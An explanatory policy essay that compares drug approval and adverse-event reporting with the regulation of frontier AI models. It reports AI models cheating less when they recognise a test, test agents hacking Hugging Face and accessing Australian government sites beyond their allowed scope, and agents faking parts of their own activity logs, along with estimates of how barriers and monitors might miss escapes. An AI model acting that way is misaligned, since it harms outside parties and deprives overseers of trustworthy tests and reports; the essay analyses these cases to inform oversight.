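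A newer result suggests a large effect in at least one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a developer could get a much better score by making the test obvious.

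*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess one Anthropic model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test. In September, OpenAI cautioned in its GPT-6 Astra report that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

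Regulators have dealt with test detection before, when Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Developers can likewise test models on realistic work. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

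Testing models on ordinary coding tasks helps most with detecting everyday misconduct, because these tasks rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. A scenario that does is more likely to look staged. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated emissions tests, so investigators could find the deception in the code. A language model, however, could behave better in tests without anyone having programmed it to, and nobody can yet read its weights well enough to rule this out.

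In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, since they may have learned to avoid detection. The FDA doesn't normally face this problem, because drugs don't learn to hide their side effects. A regulator that can't tell whether an AI model is behaving well or hiding its misbehavior can't base approval on test results alone.

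### What "effective" would mean

Drug trials mainly test whether a drug works, while most AI evaluations look for dangers. The AI Now Institute thinks regulators should ask for evidence of both safety and benefits. Without evidence of specific benefits, a regulator can't judge whether they outweigh the harms. AI Now would have developers explain what problem a system addresses, how the system works and what good it does, and would count benefits to society as well as profits.

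It acknowledges that this is harder for AI than for drugs. A system may work in a controlled setting and fail in practice, and makers of general-purpose models rarely make claims precise enough to test. A drug trial also can't be designed without a specific claim about what the drug does.

The main objection is that users can often judge the benefits for themselves. This is a good argument against making a developer prove the value of every use of a chatbot, which would take thousands of trials and prevent little harm beyond users' disappointment.

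Users are not always good judges of whether AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge how a tool affects their own work. Over the weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less confident that it did.

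AI Now also points out that the user of an AI system is often not the person it affects. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants can see that it saves time, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether it chose well and may not know it was used. The buyer's satisfaction is therefore a poor surrogate endpoint, and a regulator could reasonably demand a trial that measures, for example, how well the people the software selects later perform. Evidence of benefit matters for safety decisions too, because a regulator can't sensibly restrict a model that helps attackers find software flaws without some idea of how much it helps defenders.

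### A safety case instead of a trial

If no trial can establish whether a frontier model is safe, a regulator could accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require one for offshore oil platforms, where the risk of explosion can't be tested in a randomised trial. The operator breaks the overall claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains what would happen if one of these claims were wrong.

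An AI developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. METR used a simple version of the first argument for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not trust any of its time horizon measurements for the model, but other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

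A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence and make their weaknesses explicit. It can also keep the burden of proof on the developer, since a regulator can reject a flawed argument. But safety cases still need good tests. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the primary evidence for safety cases across the industry. A claim that a model is unable to do harm depends on how hard the testers tried, and a claim that it would not try to do harm depends on tests the model may recognise. Developers also become unable to claim that a model can't do harm as models improve. Once OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could attack well-protected systems, it had to rely much more on safeguards and on the model's good behaviour.

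An argument also leaves more to judgement than a trial does. Two reviewers of the same trial can at least agree on whether it met its endpoint, but they may disagree completely about whether an argument is convincing. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although the fleet had a safety case. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A regulator would need staff who could challenge a developer's argument and enough access to check the facts behind it.

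### Trial methods and the law

Congress also required safety tests for drugs before good trials were common. Controlled trials were rare when it did so in 1938, and one of the first modern randomised trials was published in Britain in 1948. It tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, and 4 of 55 treated patients died within six months, compared with 14 of 52 in the control group. The 1962 law called for well-controlled investigations, but the FDA did not define these in regulations until 1970. The law gave companies a reason to pay for better trials, which in turn let the FDA demand stronger evidence.

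One reasonable argument for starting with imperfect AI evaluations is that a crude test can be worth requiring if it catches basic mistakes, as testing on a few animals would have done with Elixir Sulfanilamide. Requiring approval would also give developers more reason to give outside testers time and access, and to pay for research on tests that models can't recognise as tests.

The history of drug trials is less encouraging for tests of the gravest AI dangers. Drug researchers could improve their methods because patients recovered or died within months or years, and counting deaths in a trial could expose a misleading surrogate endpoint. Researchers could improve tests for hacking in a similar way, since attacks happen all the time. But they could only check tests for help with biological weapons this way by waiting for real attacks to happen.

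## Adverse events and the measurement of AI harm

A drug can pass every trial and still have a serious side effect that none of the participants suffered. Drug regulators expect this, so they collect reports of harm for as long as a drug is on sale. A regulator for AI would depend on such reports even more, since it would have to approve models on weaker evidence. But people may fail to notice some AI harms, and others could do so much damage the first time that it would be too late to learn from them.

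### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − p, so n independent patients all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with a trial in which nobody's liver failed, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a clean trial only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

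Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A trial in which 3,000 people took the drug with no cases of liver failure is therefore still consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be zero, but if it is 1 in 1,000 and a million people take the drug, about 1,000 of them will have liver failure. The upper limit is usually higher, because many participants are in the control group. In a trial of 3,000 people where only 1,500 took the drug, it is 1 in 500. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 patients, a hundred times as many as in a large phase 3 trial.

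The rule also describes an unusually easy case, in which a single event would be enough to signal a problem. Some people's livers fail without any drug, so one case of liver failure in a trial often doesn't prove that the drug caused it.

### Finding side effects after sale

The discovery of a side effect often starts with one patient. A doctor may publish a case report, as Leslie Florence did when his patients on thalidomide developed nerve damage, or may contact the manufacturer or the FDA. A manufacturer that learns of a serious adverse event must report it to the FDA within 15 days if the drug's label doesn't mention it.

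The FDA's database, long known as the Adverse Event Reporting System, has been receiving about two million reports a year. To interpret them, the agency needs to know how often the same events happen without the drug. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and liver failure affects 1 in 100,000 people a year without it. About ten of those taking the drug will have liver failure even if it is harmless. If the FDA received five reports of liver failure, the drug would look safe.

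It might not be, because most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in 2006 and found a median rate of 94%. At that rate, five reports would correspond to about 83 cases, eight times the background rate. The share of cases that get reported varies from drug to drug, so the FDA can't estimate the true number by multiplying reports by a fixed factor.

Analysts partly avoid this problem by comparing drugs with one another. If liver failure appears in 5% of the reports on one drug and 1% of the reports on all others, they look more closely at that drug. They don't need to know how many people took it. But publicity can mislead them, because doctors are more likely to report a side effect they have just read about. To test a suspicion, the FDA can search insurance claims and medical records through its Sentinel system and compare people who took the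 drug with similar people who didn't.

The agency can also require the manufacturer to run another study, but this is often slow. Moore and Furberg, whom Carpenter and Ezell cite, found that after five years sponsors had completed only 26 of 85 such studies and submitted another 8 for review. The remaining 60% were unfinished.

### Why doctors noticed thalidomide

Without thalidomide, phocomelia affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 babies. A doctor who delivered 200 babies a year for 40 years would probably never see it, so two or three cases within a few months needed an explanation.

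Identifying thalidomide as the cause still took skill. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents of deformed children and to their doctors. According to *US Regulatory Response*, about 20% of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, but the figure rose to half when Lenz asked all the parents specifically about the drug. A woman could easily forget a sleeping pill she had taken months earlier, especially one that everybody considered harmless. Asking about a specific drug can also produce false memories, so investigators put the same question to mothers of healthy children.

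Lenz had started from the deformed children and looked for a cause. He told Grünenthal of his suspicion on 15 November 1961 and announced it at a medical meeting a few days later. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride looked instead at the women who had taken the drug. He wrote to The Lancet that almost 20% of their babies had severe abnormalities, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general.

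Thalidomide's side effect was among the easiest to detect after a drug goes on sale, because the injury was visible and otherwise rare, and the drug made it far more likely. Even so, thalidomide had been on the market for four years and had injured thousands of children by the time the link was found.

A drug that raises the rate of a common illness can do more damage before anyone is sure the drug is responsible. Suppose 1% of a group of older patients have a heart attack each year and a painkiller raises this to 1.5%. A doctor with 50 such patients would see a heart attack every 16 months instead of every two years, and couldn't tell which ones the drug had caused. A trial would need about 7,700 people per group to detect the difference reliably, according to the formula for comparing two rates.

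The arthritis drug Vioxx was such a case. It went on sale in 1999, and a trial the next year raised suspicions about heart attacks, but its manufacturer, Merck, argued that the comparison drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. A team led by David Graham of the FDA estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That is many times the number of children thalidomide injured, but doctors could not have known which individual cases Vioxx had caused.

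### A million clean sessions

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can collect evidence much faster than a drug company. If people start a billion sessions a day, they start a million in under 90 seconds. The company can also release a new version to a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else, which amounts to a cheap controlled trial.

But the number of uses also makes small rates matter. By the rule of three, a million sessions without a harmful event are still consistent with a rate as high as 3 per million, which is up to 3,000 events a day at a billion sessions a day. To show that an event happens less than once a day at this volume, the developer would need three billion sessions without one, which three days of real use could supply, but only after release.

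Even these figures are too optimistic, because the rule assumes that uses are independent. One patient's liver failure doesn't cause another's, but every copy of a model has the same weights and tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 different requests 1,000 times each, and the model always answers a given request the same way. These million sessions give only 1,000 independent results, so the limit is 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a million. After release, somebody who finds a wording that defeats the model's safeguards can post it online, and thousands of people can use it the same day.

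AI agents can also act together. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Counting this as 700 separate failures makes little sense, but counting it as one leaves out how many agents took part.

A session also counts as clean if it caused harm that nobody noticed. If monitoring catches a tenth of harmful events, a million clean sessions still allow a true rate of up to 30 per million, or 30,000 a day. Someone with liver failure goes to hospital, but someone who gets bad legal advice from a chatbot may not find out for years. The model may also hide what it did, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did by faking parts of their own activity logs.

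A developer can use past sessions to predict future ones only if conditions stay the same, but developers and customers keep changing models after release, and attackers study a model's defences and adapt. Data from an old version are still useful when the new version is similar, but nobody knows how much less weight to give them.

AI may also have an equivalent of Vioxx. If chatbots made users slightly more likely to become depressed, or helped criminals commit a few percent more fraud, the extra cases would look like the ones that happen anyway. The developer could compare groups of users, but it would need their medical records to study depression. Comparing users would not reveal the fraud if the victims had never used the chatbot.

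### Harms without a list or a probability

Drug regulators mostly know what they are looking for. Carpenter and Ezell write that the number of things that could go wrong with a drug is infinite in theory but usually manageable in practice. Researchers can estimate, for example, how often liver damage leads to a transplant or death, and a subfield studies the damage that cancer treatments do to the heart.

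For AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. An AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national power grid is an example, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate. In the second, which John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty", people can't even list all the possible events.

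Testing is a poor way to fill gaps in a list of harms, because testers choose scenarios they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen.

Drug regulators have been surprised too. Kelsey worried about thalidomide in pregnancy but did not foresee missing limbs. After the disaster, researchers knew to look for damage to the fetus, and in the 1970s the FDA introduced categories that ranked drugs by their risk in pregnancy. A danger discovered in 1961 is still worth checking for because the human body changes so slowly, but a list of AI dangers goes out of date as models gain new abilities.

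Without probabilities, a regulator can't calculate the expected harm from a model. It could judge each option by its worst imaginable outcome, but people can imagine any model causing a global catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell reject the idea that an imagined catastrophe alone justifies the strictest response, and they say that anyone imagining one must also consider how people would react to the danger. A more useful approach is to limit exposure. Unless it has already published the weights, a developer can offer a model to a few thousand users, watch what happens and then expand access. This reduces the damage even from dangers that nobody has thought of.

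### Harms that spread and harms that happen once

Harm from an AI model is harder to trace than a drug injury when the victims never used the model. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks from frontier models as potentially contagious. Regulators have some experience with contagious risks from biological medicines, which can carry infections, but specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs of those infections. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available AI models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves from one device to the next.

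The number of harmful sessions is a poor measure of damage that spreads from one computer to another. If each infected computer infects two more, a single release leads to more than a million new infections in the twentieth round. Even one such release per billion sessions could therefore be intolerable.

Post-market surveillance also works only if the early cases are small enough to serve as a warning. Suppose AI created a 10% chance each year of a disaster that would kill a million people. The expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, but in most years there would be none. After three years, there would still be a 73% chance that no disaster had occurred. The 3/n approximation doesn't work for so few years, but the exact calculation shows that three years without a disaster are consistent with an annual risk of up to 63%. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but any case for a low risk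 has to rest on evidence other than the clean record, such as what models can do and how well the safeguards work.

### What AI developers have to report

No federal law in the United States requires developers to report AI incidents, but three states have passed laws that do. California's SB 53 took effect in 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds:

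- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

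In California, developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

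The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

| Rules | Reportable event | Recipient | Deadline |
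|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for drugs | Serious adverse event that is not on the label, whatever the cause | FDA | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
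| EU code of practice | Serious incident | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most others |

California copied the FDA's 15-day deadline but not its low threshold for reporting. A drug company reports an event first, and the agency later determines whether the drug caused it. An AI developer in California must first decide whether an incident meets a complicated definition, and has to report it only if it does.

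### The first test of the state laws

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, usually death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena think the attack might have counted as the fourth kind, deception. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had not set out to make them escape. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which was the most difficult condition. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge this until they have the information a report would provide.

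At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The office later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, but a law on AI safety incidents is too narrow if it doesn't cover AI agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company.

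The public has instead learned about incidents mainly from companies, journalists and outside researchers. Matias and Zhang write that after the attack, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. People find more cases once they know what to look for, as Lenz did when he asked mothers about thalidomide by name. In September OpenAI disclosed six more AI incidents, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

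Voluntary disclosure lets a company decide what outsiders can examine. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the attack, but they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general had since subpoenaed the company for more details.

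California is now trying to widen SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agencies' November recommendations include broader reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

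It is too early to judge the other rules. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on models only since August.

### Near misses

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, society may suffer serious harm first. Reports of near misses, in which something went wrong but did little damage, could provide some of the missing evidence before a disaster happens.

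Aviation shows why such reports need to reach other companies. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

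Near misses also help estimate how often rare events happen. Suppose a model tries to escape in 1 of 1,000 tests, the barriers around the test fail in 1 of 50 attempts, and monitors miss 1 of 20 escapes. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens once in a million tests. A developer would need about three million tests without an undetected escape to show directly that the rate is no higher than that, but it could estimate each of the three rates from a much smaller number of near misses.

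The weak point is the assumption that the barriers and monitors fail independently. A model clever enough to break through the barriers may also be clever enough to deceive the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the escapes instead of a twentieth, the rate of undetected escapes is one in 100,000, ten times as high. A developer that had seen only a few escapes might not be able to tell which miss rate was correct.

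Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. Most of these reports could be periodic, with rapid reports only for emergencies. This would resemble the FDA's system, in which companies report the most serious new drug reactions quickly and the rest on a regular schedule. Arnold and Llerena also want officials to be able to investigate and to update the rules as they learn what matters.

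A badly designed reporting duty could make matters worse. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it has a reason to do fewer of them. The most careful developer may look like the most dangerous one because it finds and reports more faults. Minimum testing standards and aviation-style confidential reporting would reduce both problems.

A legal duty to report would not produce a useful database straight away either. A federal advisory committee has recommended a reporting system for AI, using the FDA's as a reference point, but Carpenter and Ezell expect that agreeing on common standards will take considerable time and money, as it did for drugs. Officials will find it hard to combine developers' reports until developers describe incidents in comparable terms.

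Some dangers also produce few informative near misses. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions several apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. Such reports show that people are trying, but if the model refused to help, they don't show whether its help would have made the attempt succeed.

The largest gap concerns models that anyone can download. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the frontier, and a developer can't see what people do with weights on their own computers. Matias and Zhang therefore argue for incident reporting independent of developers. A company that suffered an attack could then report it without knowing which model the attacker had used. Investigators would still have to identify the model. Hugging Face's attackers were easier to trace than most because they were running on OpenAI's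 own systems.

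## Harm before sale and development outside the system

Requiring approval before sale works for drugs because an unsold drug harms almost no one. The main exceptions are people in clinical trials, and the rules for investigational drugs protect them. Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize an abandoned compound for another use. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, and the developer can benefit from it without ever selling it, so a regulator that waits for its release could act too late.

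### What can go wrong before release

Someone might steal the model by copying its weights, which would give them the whole product, whereas a person who steals a drug gets only a limited number of pills. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and could be transferred over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The thief would still need expensive computers to run the model, but could run it without the developer's filters and monitoring.

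The developer can also use the model internally without approval, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main challenges for its own licensing plan. The threat of being refused approval is weaker for an AI developer than for a drug company, because the developer can still use an unreleased model to write software and run experiments.

Some of those experiments may help to build the next model. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. Amodei says models can't yet do this on their own but could in the near future, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If he is right, a fault in one model could affect its successor before a regulator had examined either.

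A model under test can also reach systems that belong to other people, which happened repeatedly in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

In June, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, according to the company's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The company apologised afterwards, in September.

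OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack on Hugging Face as the most severe activity of this kind the company has found. The attack came mainly from a research model that only OpenAI's own staff could use.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number probably overstates the problem, because it included failed attempts and incidents from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world. But some affected outsiders. For example, OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

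A rule that covered only sales would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved. Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An approval rule could even make such attacks more likely if it did not also cover how developers run tests. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. A regulator would demand this kind of test before release, and more tests would mean more chances for an accident.

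In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue for such a law. They attribute the summer's harm to badly designed experiments rather than to products that went wrong in use. Better containment might have prevented it, but they doubt that any containment will always hold a sufficiently capable model that tries to escape. Developers could avoid the most dangerous experiments until their controls improve, but a company that does so alone may fall behind its competitors. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research.

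In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health set a precedent outside drug law when it issued guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The guidelines required stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous and prohibited some experiments. But they were binding only on government-funded researchers, and companies followed them voluntarily. Companies build almost all frontier models, so protocols for AI would have to be required by law.

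### How the law controls drug experiments

The investigational new drug rules already regulate drugs that are not yet approved for sale. The sponsor must file an application and wait 30 days before the first human trial. During the trial, the sponsor must report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction within seven days if the drug may have caused it. The doctors who run the trial must account for their supplies of the drug and return what is left.

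Several parties can stop a drug trial or their part in it. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, and the sponsor can't resume until the agency agrees. The ethics board can suspend the research at its own hospital. A sponsor that finds an unreasonable risk has to stop the trial, and participants can leave at any time. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but OpenAI itself would decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

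The protection of participants is harder to copy. A drug trial mainly endangers people who have agreed to take part, and the ethics board can check what the researchers told them. An AI experiment may endanger strangers. Nobody asked Hugging Face for consent, and no developer could get consent from everyone its agents might affect. An AI rule would instead have to require developers to contain their experiments and to warn outsiders quickly if containment fails.

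An AI version of these rules would need a decision at three stages:

| Stage | What the developer would file | What the regulator could do | Closest drug rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Forecast of the model's abilities, security plan, schedule of tests during training | Refuse the run, limit its size or stop it partway | Animal tests and the 30-day wait |
| Before internal use | Early test results, proposed tasks, plans for containment and monitoring | Restrict the model's tools and tasks, or keep it out of AI research | Phased human trials |
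| Before outside release | Full test results, record of incidents, safeguards for users | Refuse release, limit the number of users or keep the weights private | New drug application |

### Before a large training run

At the first stage there is no finished model, so the regulator would have to rely on forecasts from smaller ones. *Certified Safe* suggests estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints (saved versions of the unfinished model) to find out how predictably they improve. If the abilities exceeded the forecast, the regulator could stop the training run.

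Drug researchers take a similar precaution by raising doses in small steps. In 2006 a London clinic gave an experimental antibody to six men in little more than an hour, without waiting to see how the first one reacted. All six suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators then advised sponsors to leave time between doses for the first few volunteers.

If a regulator required a checkpoint each time the total computation doubled, the last one before the end of a 100-day run at constant speed would come on day 50. Half of the training would then happen without another check. A regulator would need more frequent checks towards the end, when the model is also likely to be most capable.

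The regulator could check security more easily than forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new AI rules but considers security requirements for training the least controversial proposal. Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a company might not wait unless its rivals had to do the same.

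### Before internal use

The second stage would have to begin before the developer tests the model with tools that could affect outside systems. Otherwise an accident like the one at Hugging Face could happen while the developer was still collecting evidence for its application. The developer could run the first tests in strict isolation and ask for more access as the results came in.

Lorica calls it reasonable in principle to evaluate a model before it helps develop its successor, but doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. Another proposal would require three to nine months of public use before a model is used in this way. Lorica objects that public use may not reveal the dangers of giving a model access to a developer's research tools. The requirement would also reverse the order of a drug trial by exposing the public before a small, closely watched group.

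In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

The proposal would slow AI development only a little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the waiting period to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on a speculative forecast, but this explanation for the small delay is convincing.

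Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day promise as hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of recursive self-improvement. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 90-day waits would total about a year and a half. Even the longer waits would not satisfy someone who wants development to stop.

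A short wait could still be useful for testing. Fourteen days is about as long as METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. With 60 to 90 days, outside testers could try more tasks and follow up on odd results. But the wait would end regardless of what they found, and no one would have the equivalent of the FDA's power to impose a hold.

Amodei's other principles would give the government that power. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his view that the government should be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. He wants these decisions to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Combined with the wait, these principles would come close to the investigational drug rules.

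Deciding what the rule covers would still be hard. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would count as self-improvement, and what would happen if the agent also ran the experiments and chose the best results. Anthropic's promise applies to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A company could disagree with a regulator about the aim of almost any software, so a workable rule would probably have to list permitted tasks.

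### Before outside release

By the third stage, the regulator would have followed the model since before training and could review it more quickly. Unlike the voluntary review in the 2026 executive order, this review could end in a refusal.

Publishing a model's weights should require separate permission, because evidence that the model is safe behind the company's filters doesn't show that it would be safe without them.

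### How to find unapproved development

Premarket approval would not work if developers could avoid the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies find it hard to hide their work because they depend on other institutions that make it visible. A company needs a patent to protect its profits, and a patent puts the molecule on the public record. It also needs hospitals and clinics to run its trials, and insurers usually pay only for recognised products. Sellers of dietary supplements and people who grow their own cannabis still operate at the edges of the system, but it would be very hard to develop and sell a major new medicine in secret.

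An AI developer can keep its weights and methods secret, test a model on its own computers and use it without an insurer's approval. Since no outsider need know about the model, the best way to detect it may be through the computers used to train it. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. The run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, and a company that rents out the chips could report the customer.

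Tracking computation would detect a large training run but reveal little about what the model could do. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so a high electricity bill doesn't show which they are doing. Some developers also own their data centres, so no independent landlord can report them. *Certified Safe* made better tracking of computation one of its three urgent recommendations in 2024.

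Inspectors inside the company could see more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating American nuclear plant. Anthropic has voluntarily begun giving METR's researchers access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to do the same. Even then, as Carpenter and Ezell foresaw, a regulator could see the laboratory but miss some of the tests. Inspectors would need access to records of what models had done, including runs the company considered failures.

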